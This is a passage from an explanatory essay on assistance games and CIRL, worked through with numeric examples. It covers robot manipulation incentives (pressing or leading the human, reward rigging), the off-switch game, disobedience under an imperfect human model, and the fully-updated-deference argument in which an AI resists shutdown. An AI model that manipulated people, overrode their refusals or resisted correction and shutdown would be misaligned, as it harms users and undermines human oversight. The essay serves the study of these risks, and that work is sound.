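The middle option is at least as good as the first when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), which means θ ≥ 41/92, and at least as good as the last when θ ≤ 51/92. A human who takes the robot's reaction into account therefore makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554), the thresholds in the 2016 paper. The robot's replies are still the best ones when she follows this rule, so neither player can do better by changing only its own policy.

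If the human acts as if alone, the total is 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ. That larger value averages 3/4, so the expected total is 69. Teaching adds 5 when θ is one half, and this gain falls linearly to 0 at each threshold. The average gain is therefore the area of a triangle with base 10/92 and height 5, which is 25/92, or about 0.27.

| What happens | Expected total |
| --- | --- |
| The robot ignores what the human makes | 51.5 |
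| She makes one of each when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3 | 68.11 |
| She acts as if alone | 69 |
| She makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 | 69.27 |
| The robot knows θ from the start | 69.28 |

Most of the benefit comes from the robot using the human's signals at all. Teaching captures nearly all of the rest, but that gain is small here because the two policies differ for only about 11 per cent of the possible values of θ. The second row shows that a human who sends the middle signal too often does worse than one who doesn't try to teach.

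Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that expert demonstrations are not always the human's best response to a robot that expects them. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption IRL relies on. Breaking it does no harm in this game because the robot would respond to each signal the same way whether it expected an expert or a teacher.

The gain can be much larger. In a simulated navigation task, the human steers a robot around a grid, and the robot then navigates on its own from a random starting point. An expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. A teaching human also visits other good spots. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) reports how much reward the robot lost because it did not know θ. With three features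 to learn about, the loss was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after teaching. With ten, it was 16.1 and 4.3. A program played the human in these tests, so the results do not show how well real people teach.

### Reducing the game to a problem for one agent

Games in which several players have private information are generally very hard to solve, because each player may have to consider what the others believe, what the others think they believe, and so on. A CIRL game is easier because the only private information is θ, which only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP with a single agent that can't see the whole state.

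The single agent in this reduction is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything both players see but does not know θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible value of θ. In the office, one such rule is "two staples if θ is below 41/92, two paperclips if it is above 51/92, and otherwise one of each". The human applies the rule to her own θ. The coordinator sees her action, uses it to learn about θ, and chooses the next instructions.

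The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies by instructing each player to do what that player's policy would do. The human and the robot can also reproduce any plan of the coordinator's by simulating it, because both have seen everything the coordinator has seen. The coordinator's best plan is therefore as good as the best pair of policies. The hidden state in the coordinator's problem is just the state of the world together with θ, so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of values of θ.

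In any POMDP, the agent can act optimally without remembering its whole history if it tracks its belief, the probability it assigns to each hidden state. The robot has no private information, so its belief about θ is the same as the coordinator's. Therefore, in some optimal pair of policies, the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its belief, and the human's depend only on those and θ.

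The robot updates its belief b by Bayes' rule. After the human takes action a_H in state s, the new belief is

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, θ) × b(θ),

where P is the probability that a human who wants θ would take this action, and "∝" means that the robot rescales the results so that they add up to 1. P is the human model, and everything the robot learns about θ passes through it.

The reduced problem can still be very large. If θ has eleven possible values and the human has three actions, the coordinator has to choose among 3¹¹ = 177,147 rules that map θ to her action at every step. Hadfield-Menell shows how to avoid listing them. The human knows θ, so an algorithm can directly compute her best reply to each plan the robot might follow.

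A more basic limitation is that the theorem describes the best the two players can do if they agree on their policies before the human learns θ, but engineers can program only the robot. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) addresses part of this problem with algorithms for players who interact repeatedly, and measures how far the players' results fall short of those of the best joint policies.

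### A human who teaches and sometimes makes mistakes

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replace the perfectly rational human with one who usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones. The probability that she takes action a_H is proportional to

e^(β × Q),

where Q is the result the team can expect after that action, and β measures how reliably she chooses well. With β = 5, an action that lowers the team's chance of success by 0.2 is about 0.37 times as likely as the better one. Q includes the benefit of a better-informed robot, so she tends to teach whenever teaching helps with the task. The robot knows this and interprets her actions accordingly.

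In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. Only the robot can toast the bread or purée the tomatoes for the soup. At her second turn, the human waits. A robot running standard IRL assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe, and it fails to work out what she wants. A robot that expects her to teach sees the same behavior but reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it concludes that she wants soup.

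Fisac and colleagues then computed the chance of cooking the right meal when there were four possible recipes.

| Human's reliability | Standard IRL | CIRL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

CIRL has the largest advantage when the human is fairly reliable. When she acts almost at random, no robot can learn much from her actions.

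The human model comes from research on how people teach one another. It assumes that the human sees the robot's action before choosing her own and can work out what the robot believes, with some allowance for error. No people took part in this test, and the simulated human followed exactly the model that the robot assumed. The results therefore show how much a robot can gain from expecting to be taught if that expectation is correct.

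Even two perfectly rational players may misunderstand each other if they follow different conventions. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, the human can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The natural convention is that each button requests the object of the same color, but the opposite convention works equally well if both players follow it. If the human follows one and the robot the other, she gets the wrong object every time. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on the convention that stands out, and think robots will probably need to account for this.

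Players can also get stuck with a poor convention. Hadfield-Menell constructs a game in which the human can demonstrate a task equally well by two routes, and the robot must later decide whether to cross lava. The human could use her choice of route to tell the robot whether she minds it crossing lava. But if the robot ignores her choice, she has no reason to prefer either route, and if she chooses at random, the robot has no reason to pay attention to her choice. Each policy is a best response to the other, yet both players would do better if they used the signal.

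### One policy that learns and acts

Reward learning first fits a reward function and then optimises it. These two steps resemble the human's turn and the robot's turn in the office. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe such two-stage arrangements as a special case of CIRL. In the second stage, the robot acts alone and learns nothing more about θ, so the best it can do is maximise the average of the reward functions it still considers possible.

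*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a paper presented at NeurIPS in 2020, argues for dropping this separation. In an assistance game, a single policy chooses all the robot's actions, including those that gather information. The robot can therefore ask questions when the answers matter to what it is doing, wait when it is too early to act, and plan on the assumption that it will learn more later.

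Suppose the office robot could ask the human for the exact value of θ. Before she has made anything, the best it can do is make 50 of each, worth 50. If it knew θ, its output would be worth 67.8 on average, so it should ask if doing so lowers the total value by less than about 17.8. After it has seen an expert make two staples, its output is already worth 67.5 on average. Knowing θ would then add less than 0.3, even though the robot is still far from certain about it. A separate learning step designed to measure θ as precisely as possible would still have the robot ask.

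The robot can also start work before it knows what the human wants. In a version of the kitchen game by Hadfield-Menell, a sandwich takes two portions of bread and one of meat, and a tomato soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot can prepare meat first because both recipes need it. Meanwhile, the human starts on the tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste time if she were working alone, but here it lets the robot infer that she wants a sandwich.

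A robot that will later learn what the human wants has reason to keep its options open. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses games in which the robot learns the true reward function after a certain time. Until then, its best policy balances the reward it expects to earn now against its ability to pursue any of the possible goals later. For example, a robot that doesn't know whether its owner wants an old wardrobe repaired or chopped up for firewood should not chop it up before she tells it which. The analysis assumes a very simple model of the human, who either reveals her whole reward function in one turn or does nothing.

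*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for chat assistants and argues that RLHF discourages them from asking clarifying questions and from staying uncertain about what the user wants. A rater who compares two finished answers may well prefer a confident guess to a question, even if the question would have led to a better result two turns later.

### Is the human part of the environment?

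Researchers disagree about how to represent the human in these games. Fern and colleagues published *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* in 2014, two years before the CIRL paper. In it, a helper must infer a goal it cannot observe, and the human is part of the helper's environment, with a fixed way of behaving. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* models the human the same way. In CIRL, the human is a second decision-maker who chooses her policy with the robot's in mind. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Fern and colleagues with introducing assistance games, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the earlier model as a special case of CIRL.

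In both views, the human is part of the world the robot acts in, but her policy is given in advance in one view and is part of the solution in the other.

If the human's policy is given, the robot faces an ordinary POMDP and can use existing POMDP methods. The designers can also choose any model of the human, including one that makes systematic mistakes or one fitted to records of real people. But they can't use this approach to work out how she would change her behaviour as she got to know the robot, so she teaches it only if they put teaching into the model.

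If the human's policy is part of the solution, the shared reward gives her a reason to teach the robot, so the designers don't have to add teaching separately. They do have to assume that she is close to rational and that she and the robot will settle on the same convention. Hadfield-Menell uses both this approach and a fixed model of the human, and describes the fixed model as useful but says it may be wrong in important ways. A fixed model seems reasonable to me for a museum guide robot that each visitor uses once. It is less suitable for an assistant that someone uses every day, because that person will learn which requests work and adapt to it.

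For practical reasons, Laidlaw and colleagues simplify by letting the human's action depend only on the state and θ. They justify this with the 2016 result, which they say shows that some optimal human policy has this form. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem also lets the human's action depend on the robot's belief. A teacher needs this information, because a human who wants soup has to correct a robot that expects to make salad, but can just cook if the robot already knows.

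## Why manipulation is not supposed to pay in a cooperative game

According to Ji and colleagues, manipulating the human in a CIRL game "only serves to pollute an information source and does not affect r". That half-sentence contains most of the argument, which needs four premises:

1. The robot's payoff depends on θ and on what happens in the world, and not on the feedback the robot gets.
2. Nothing the robot does can change θ.
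3. The human's behaviour matters to the robot only as evidence about θ.
4. The robot knows how its own interference alters that evidence.

If all four are true, the robot can't raise its expected payoff by spoiling the evidence.

The first two premises follow from the definition of the game. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a later paper on whether a robot would let people switch it off, describes the key idea of CIRL as having the robot maximise a reward signal that it is uncertain about and doesn't observe. The game also keeps θ fixed, although what real people want can change. The definition doesn't guarantee the other two premises. A CIRL game can violate the third, and the fourth depends on whether the designers gave the robot a correct human model.

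### A choice between two products

Suppose the human wants one of two products, A or B, and the robot thinks both equally likely. The robot always succeeds at making A but succeeds at B only 60 per cent of the time. A working product of the kind she wants is worth 1 to her, and anything else is worth 0.

The robot can ask her which one she wants. If it asks plainly, she names the right one 90 per cent of the time. If it presses her by repeating the question until it gets the answer it is looking for, she always says A. At the end, she rates the result 1 if it is a working product of the kind she named, and 0 otherwise.

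| | Expected rating | Expected true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask plainly and make what she names | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Press her and make A | 1 | 0.5 |

When the robot asks plainly, she says A half the time, which leads to a rating of 1, and B the other half, which leads to an average rating of 0.6. The true value is lower because she sometimes names the wrong product: 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.72. When the robot presses her, it makes a working A every time and always gets the top rating, but she wanted A in only half the cases.

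A robot that maximises ratings therefore pressures her, while a CIRL robot asks plainly. The CIRL robot could also pressure her and then disregard the answer, but it would face the same choice as before it asked, between making A (worth 0.5) and making B (worth 0.3).

Milder pressure has a proportionally smaller effect. If it turns an answer of B into A with probability q, the expected rating is 0.8 + 0.2q and the expected true value is 0.72 − 0.22q. Any pressure therefore raises the rating-maximiser's expected reward and lowers the CIRL robot's.

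### Why a spoiled answer is never worth more

Pressing the human replaces whatever she would have said with A. Statisticians call this a garbling, meaning that one signal is turned into another by a fixed or random rule that depends only on the original signal, not on the fact it describes. A smudged copy of a letter is a garbling of the letter.

*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a theorem that the statistician proved in the early 1950s. It implies that a decision-maker who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule never does better with a garbled signal than with the original, whatever the decision or the decision-maker's prior beliefs, because anyone who has the original can garble it themselves. A robot that has heard the human's plain answer could still replace every B with an A and collect 0.5, so having the plain answer can't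 leave it worse off than having the pressed one.

However, a garbled signal can be worth as much as the original. Suppose the robot succeeds at B only 5 per cent of the time. Even after she says B, it expects 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 from making B and 0.1 from making A, so it should make A whatever she says. Since her answer is then worth nothing to the robot, it loses nothing by pressing her. The robot would press her if doing so also saved her a minute that she valued.

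A distortion that the robot can reverse doesn't reduce its reward either. In an example from *Human Control* (2023), the human prefers option 0, 1 or 2, and manipulation makes her report the next number up, with 2 becoming 0. The best CIRL policy in this example is to manipulate her and then decode her report, but this policy does badly if the robot's model of her reaction is wrong.

The theorem also depends on the agent updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) notes that under certain other updating rules, a more informative signal leads to a worse result in some decisions. A trained neural network may follow Bayes' rule only roughly, so we can't assume that it always benefits from a more informative signal.

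### Why the robot cannot steer its own belief

The robot is better at making A than B, so it would be convenient if the human wanted A. But the robot can't expect any way of asking to make it more confident that she does. Before it asks, it gives A a probability of 0.5. A plain answer moves this to 0.9 or 0.1, and because both answers are equally likely, the average is still 0.5. In general,

P(wants A) = P(says A) × P(wants A | says A) + P(says B) × P(wants A | says B),

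where the left side is the robot's belief before the answer and the right side is the average of its possible beliefs afterwards.

Now suppose the robot presses her enough to turn half of her B answers into A. She then says A 75 per cent of the time, but the robot knows its pressure produced some of those answers, so hearing A raises its belief only to about 0.63. Hearing B still lowers it to 0.1. The average, weighted by how often she gives each answer, is again 0.5. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the general pattern, in which a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

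The rating-maximiser has no such limit. Its target is the answer itself, and it can make A as likely an answer as it wants.

### The same argument as a causal diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* reaches a similar conclusion with causal influence diagrams. It calls CIRL a form of direct learning, in which an agent tries to maximise the intended reward function and uses data from the user to learn what that function is. Such an agent has no implemented reward function to tamper with, at least on a conceptual level. It could still interfere with the data, and the paper's Claim 4 concerns its reasons for doing so. The claim rests on three assumptions:

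- The data is private to the agent, meaning that it has no direct effect on the state of the world.
- The data is uninformative about how the state will change. In the diagram, no arrow runs from the intended reward function to the states.
- The rewards do not depend on the data.

According to Claim 4, the only instrumental goal the agent may have for the data is to make it more informative about the intended reward function.

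The example with the two products shows how the proof works. Let Q be the robot's way of asking, D the human's answer, M the product the robot makes and V its value to her. The arrows are:

- Q → D and θ → D (her answer depends on how the robot asks and on what she wants);
- D → M (an information link);
- M → V and θ → V.

The only path from D to V passes through M, the robot's own decision. By the rule for such paths, the robot has a reason to influence D only if this makes D more informative. No arrow points to θ, so the robot can't influence it. For a robot that maximises ratings, the utility is the rating instead of V, and D has a direct arrow to it. The robot can then benefit from changing her answer even if it learns nothing from it.

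Because of this difference, the standard agent in the grid world with rocks and diamonds avoids the user, while a direct learning agent that trusts her goes to her as soon as possible, finds out what she wants and then does it. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source of corrections, the direct learning agent would ignore those corrections.

### When the human's actions also change the world

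Two of the assumptions behind Claim 4 fail in the general CIRL game. In the definition by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human's action is an input to both the transition function and the reward function. When she makes two staples in the office, the robot learns something about θ, and the office also has two more staples. Her behaviour matters to the robot for its effects as well as for what it reveals, so Premise 3 is false in general.

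This can give the robot a reason to steer her. Suppose that when she names a product, she also orders the parts for it, so the robot can make only what she names. Suppose also that a broken machine has cut the robot's chance of success with B to 5 per cent. If the robot asks plainly, the expected value is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.47. If it presses her, she orders the parts for A and the expected value is 0.5, so the CIRL robot now presses her.

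The robot does this because it estimates that she will benefit. This is still manipulation, because the robot gets her to order A by wearing her down instead of giving her a reason. The robot could have told her about the broken machine, and if she then ordered A, the result would have been just as good. But the objective favours telling her only if she minds being pressured and the robot gives that enough weight.

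A weaker version of the argument still holds. A CIRL robot has no reason to influence what she does merely because a certain answer or rating counts as success, but it may have one if her actions have consequences that it expects her to value. Designers can come closer to the assumptions of Claim 4 by collecting her answers in a way that affects nothing else, for instance through a form that only the robot reads. This is hardly possible for an assistant that works alongside her all day.

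### Wanting to know more

Even when the assumptions of Claim 4 hold, the robot still has a reason to obtain more information. The designers often want this, since it leads the robot to ask questions and pay attention. But *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* mentions an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about her preferences.

If the robot knew for certain which product the human wanted, its expected value would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, compared with 0.72 after a plain answer. If an hour of questioning would remove all her mistakes, the robot will question her unless it expects the burden on her to outweigh the gain of 0.08. Whether it treats her considerately depends on how well it has estimated that burden.

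The robot may also prefer a leading question to a neutral one. Suppose it says, "You want A, don't you?" Everyone who wants A agrees, and three-quarters of those who want B insist on B. People now name the right product 87.5 per cent of the time instead of 90, but the expected value rises slightly, to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.725. Only people who want B answer wrongly, and the robot often fails to make B anyway, so each wrong answer lowers the expected value by less.

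Blackwell's theorem allows this because the answers to the leading question are not a garbling of the plain ones. An answer of B now proves that she wants B, which no scrambling of her plain answers could do. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) include the other half of the theorem, which says that if one signal is not a garbling of another, it is more valuable than the other for some decision and some prior belief. "Pollute" in Ji and colleagues' argument therefore covers only influence that removes information. Leading questions, pressure and even threats can extract information, and when they do, the argument gives a CIRL robot no reason to avoid them.

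### Learning processes that an agent can rig

CIRL is one of many designs in which an agent learns its reward function while already acting on it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies what can go wrong with such designs in general. It describes a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function R, given the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations.

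A learning process is uninfluenceable if some fact about the world determines which reward function is right, or how likely each one is, and the history only helps the agent find out what world it is in. In symbols, there must be probabilities P(R | μ) for each possible world μ such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all the possible worlds. A weaker property is that the agent's choice of policy makes no difference to the reward function it will learn on average. Armstrong and colleagues call a process with this property unriggable, and one without it riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that the robot can't expect its belief about θ to move in a chosen direction.

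The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker's goal is easier to achieve, so it yields a reward of 10, while the doctor's yields 1. The same learning rule can be any of the three types, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Goal after asking the mother | Goal after asking the father | Learning process |
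| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, and each answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

In the second row, on average, the child can't push the result towards banking. But if the parents disagree, no fact determines which career is right, and the goal depends on whom the child asks. In the last row, the child chooses a goal by choosing which parent to ask, and doesn't learn anything.

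A robot that aims to make whatever the human names also has a riggable learning process. If it asks her plainly, its goal will be A half the time, but if it presses her to name A, its goal will certainly be A. The CIRL robot's learning process is uninfluenceable because θ is a fact about the world, and the human's answers only help the robot learn its value.

### What goes wrong when the process is riggable

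An agent with a riggable process may choose an action that loses reward under every goal it is considering. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward of the child in the last row by 1. Asking her and becoming a banker gives 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father and becoming a doctor gives 1, so the child asks the mother. An agent whose goal was already fixed would only lose 1 by asking her, whichever goal it had.

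Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent following the best policy for an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty. They also prove that, for every riggable process, some reassignment of reward functions to the outcomes of learning would make the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

The researchers tested the child's problem in a small grid world. Money lies one step north of the agent, and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Reaching the money is worth 10 to a banker, reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Until the agent asks a parent, it counts only half of each career's reward. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared this agent with another whose goal was whatever she would say if asked.

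| What the parents will say | What the first agent learns to do | Reward by its own count | Correct reward | Correct reward of the second agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either, independently | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
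| Either, but they agree | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but it still asks her because only her answer makes banking its goal. In the second row, it knows that either parent would say doctor, so it avoids them both, since an answer would replace a half-share in the 10 with a goal worth 1. This is the opposite of how a CIRL robot treats information. The riggable agent treats a question as an event that changes what it is rewarded for, so it asks only when it expects the answer to increase its reward.

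An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can choose to swap the rewards, so that it earns a reward if the other side wins. Either way, the probability that it will be rewarded for a white victory is one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess deliberately is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then loses.

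The outcome of an uninfluenceable process can't be reversed in this way, though its fixed goal can still be the wrong one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same best behaviour, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. For the child with independent parents, one such counterpart has strange goals. If both parents would say banker, the right goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. If they would disagree, it is the average of the two rewards. The child that pursues these goals is discovering a fact about the world, but it still asks the father because he is closer.

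The theorem implies that a robot's learning process can satisfy the formal condition and still discover a fact other than what the human wants. In CIRL, the designers rule this out by assumption, by defining θ as the human's actual preferences, but they still have to tell the robot how her behaviour depends on θ. Armstrong and colleagues warn that much of this has to be settled rigorously in advance, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

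### The objective and the environment

Ji and colleagues' diagnosis depends on whether designers place the human inside or outside the environment. In the two-product example, however, both robots are equally able to pressure the human, and both know how she would respond, so the secure feedback assumption is false for both. They behave differently because one robot's payoff depends on her answer and the other's depends on θ.

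This example also works the same way whether the designers model her as a second player or as part of the environment. Modelling her as a player captures her incentive to teach, but the argument against manipulation doesn't use that incentive. The helper in Fern and colleagues' model also pursues a goal hidden from it, so it too would ask her plainly. A robot that maximises ratings would press her even if it modelled her as a player, as long as pressing worked.

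Designers could instead prevent the robot from pressing her. The rating-maximiser would then ask plainly and make what she named, as the CIRL robot does, and the true value would be 0.72 for both. But the designers would also have to block every other way of influencing her answer, including any that the robot discovers later.

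## Correction, shutdown and a wrong model of the human

A shutdown command is feedback, because it shows that someone thinks the robot should stop, and it may be the feedback a robot has most reason to block. A robot that maximises a fixed reward usually gets no more reward once it is off, so disabling its off switch can be an instrumental goal. A CIRL robot should instead treat the command as evidence about θ and leave the switch working. Whether it does depends on how sure it is of its goal, how reliable it thinks the human is, and whether its model of the human is right.

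### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* reduces the problem to one decision. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U and the robot does not, but the robot wants the result to be as good for her as possible. It has three options:

- act at once and bypass the human, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- tell her its plan and wait, after which she either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

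Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A human who makes no mistakes would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting for her decision yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore gains 4 on average by leaving its off switch working.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. The robot benefits because the human's choice depends on what she wants, as with the plain answer about products A and B. A shutdown caused by lightning would carry no information about U. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would yield 1 on average, compared with 2 for acting at once.

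The result therefore requires the robot to have calibrated uncertainty about its objective and to treat the human's interventions as sufficiently rational signals of that objective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates both conditions.

### Human error and the robot's confidence

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields

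0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε,

which is more than 2 as long as ε is below 0.4. A more confident robot tolerates less error.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait | Robot waits while |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10ε | ε < 0.4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10ε | ε < 0.1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10ε | ε < 0.01 |

In this example, the robot defers only while the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. That can be the right policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and they think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

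"The Off-Switch Game" also considers a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She lets the action go ahead with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to her and a larger β means more mistakes. (For Fisac and colleagues, a larger β means fewer mistakes.) With β = 5, she chooses wrongly about 45 per cent of the time when U is 1 or −1, 12 per cent when it is 10 or −10, and 0.03 per cent when it is 40 or −40. This makes the robot most willing to defer on the most important decisions. But some important decisions, such as whether to stop a system that runs a power grid, are also hard to understand, and people may be especially unreliable about those.

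Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain has such a strong incentive to wait for approval that it is too inefficient to be useful.

### A robot that listens but does not defer

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an uncertain robot might not defer. One concerns misleading signals. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking outright is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves 90 per cent of the time, and the booking is then worth 45 on average, so asking and doing what she says is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

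The gain is only 0.5, and Neth points out that Rob may mishear her. If Rob mistakes "yes" for "no", or the reverse, 2 per cent of the time, following the answer is worth 0.98 × 0.9 × 45 − 0.02 × 0.1 × 5 = 39.68, less than the value of booking outright. The gain disappears once Rob mishears about 1.2 per cent of answers.

Rob can still listen to Alice, but her answer won't change what it does. If Rob hears "no", Alice probably did say no. Booking still has an expected value of about 2.8, however, because a hotel she dislikes is worth −5 to her on average, while one she likes is worth 45. Rob therefore books the hotel despite her apparent refusal. This shows that a robot can value information about a person's wishes without being committed to following her instructions.

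The other reason is that some agents may not value learning. In 1967 Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse on average. His theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent can at best approximate it. Neth argues that an agent should sometimes refuse free information if it sees any chance that it will update wrongly.

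Neth's objections refute a guarantee for all cases, and they seem most serious for robots that are already confident. In the first off-switch example, the human's decision is worth 4 to the robot, so a small risk of misusing it would not outweigh the benefit. In the hotel example, the decision is worth only 0.5, so the same risk is more likely to outweigh it.

Neth sets aside the possibility that Rob's proposal changes what Alice wants. A robot that always lets people switch it off might still have an incentive to change their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

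### Fully updated deference

Robots become more confident as they learn. Suppose the action worth +10 or −10 comes up every day, its value never changes, and each day the human has an independent one-in-five chance of making a mistake. On the first day the robot is 60 per cent confident that the action is worth +10, so it waits for her answer. If she approves, its confidence rises to about 86 per cent, and it is then less likely to be wrong than she is. If she orders it to stop on the second day, the two answers cancel out and its confidence returns to 60 per cent. Acting is then worth 2 and stopping is worth 0, so the robot ignores the order.

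The general form of this objection is called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's AI alignment group at Berkeley. The article *updated deference* explains it using the example of an AI that is unsure which of three goals is right and believes that people know.

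To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose the three goals are equally likely, and an outcome that is ideal for one is worthless for the others. The AI can achieve a value of 1 if it pursues the right goal. People know the goal but are less capable, so they would achieve 0.6 on their own.

| What the AI does | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Guesses a goal and pursues it | 0.33 |
| Pursues the best compromise between the three | 0.5 |
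| Lets people shut it down and carry on without it | 0.6 |
| Watches people until it knows the goal, then pursues it | nearly 1 |

If the AI had only the first three options, it would accept shutdown. The fourth gives it a reason to stay on. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. An AI that foresees this may resist shutdown now so that it can act on what it learns later.

Designers probably can't remove the fourth option by making the goal impossible to learn from observation. Shutdown is attractive to the AI only because it expects people to pursue the right goal, and if they do, their behaviour is evidence about what that goal is. If people instead do things that are fairly good for all three goals, their behaviour reveals little, but a more capable AI could probably find something even better for all three.

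This isn't a problem if the AI learns what people actually want. But if none of the goals it considers is the right one, it will become confident in a wrong goal and ignore attempts to correct it. Its uncertainty therefore protects people only from the mistakes that its designers allowed for. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and willing to learn it, but it is certain that it should make paperclips.

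### Replies: when disobedience helps

One reply is that people should sometimes want a robot to disobey. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and can follow it or do something else. The human knows θ but sometimes gives a bad order. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that estimates θ from the orders and then does what is best according to that estimate.

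"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that, in a simplified setting where each step is independent of the next, the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she is not, the robot earns more by sometimes disobeying. As it learns θ, the share of orders it follows approaches the share that are best for her. The less rational she is, the more the robot can gain from disobeying in the long run, but the more slowly it learns, because her orders are poorer evidence of θ.

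*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate about whether this is desirable or a flaw. It seems desirable when the robot's model is right, which is the case Milli and colleagues' theorems cover. Milli and colleagues also warn that models of human preferences and behaviour will almost certainly contain errors. In their example, the reward is a weighted sum of two features, and the robot can take three actions with feature scores of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No choice of weights makes the middle action the single best one. If the middle action is "do nothing", the robot will never obey an order to do nothing, because under its model nobody would have a reason to give that order.

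Their findings suggest some precautions:

- A robot that leaves out something the human cares about obeys less than it should, while one that considers extra, irrelevant features obeys more. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.
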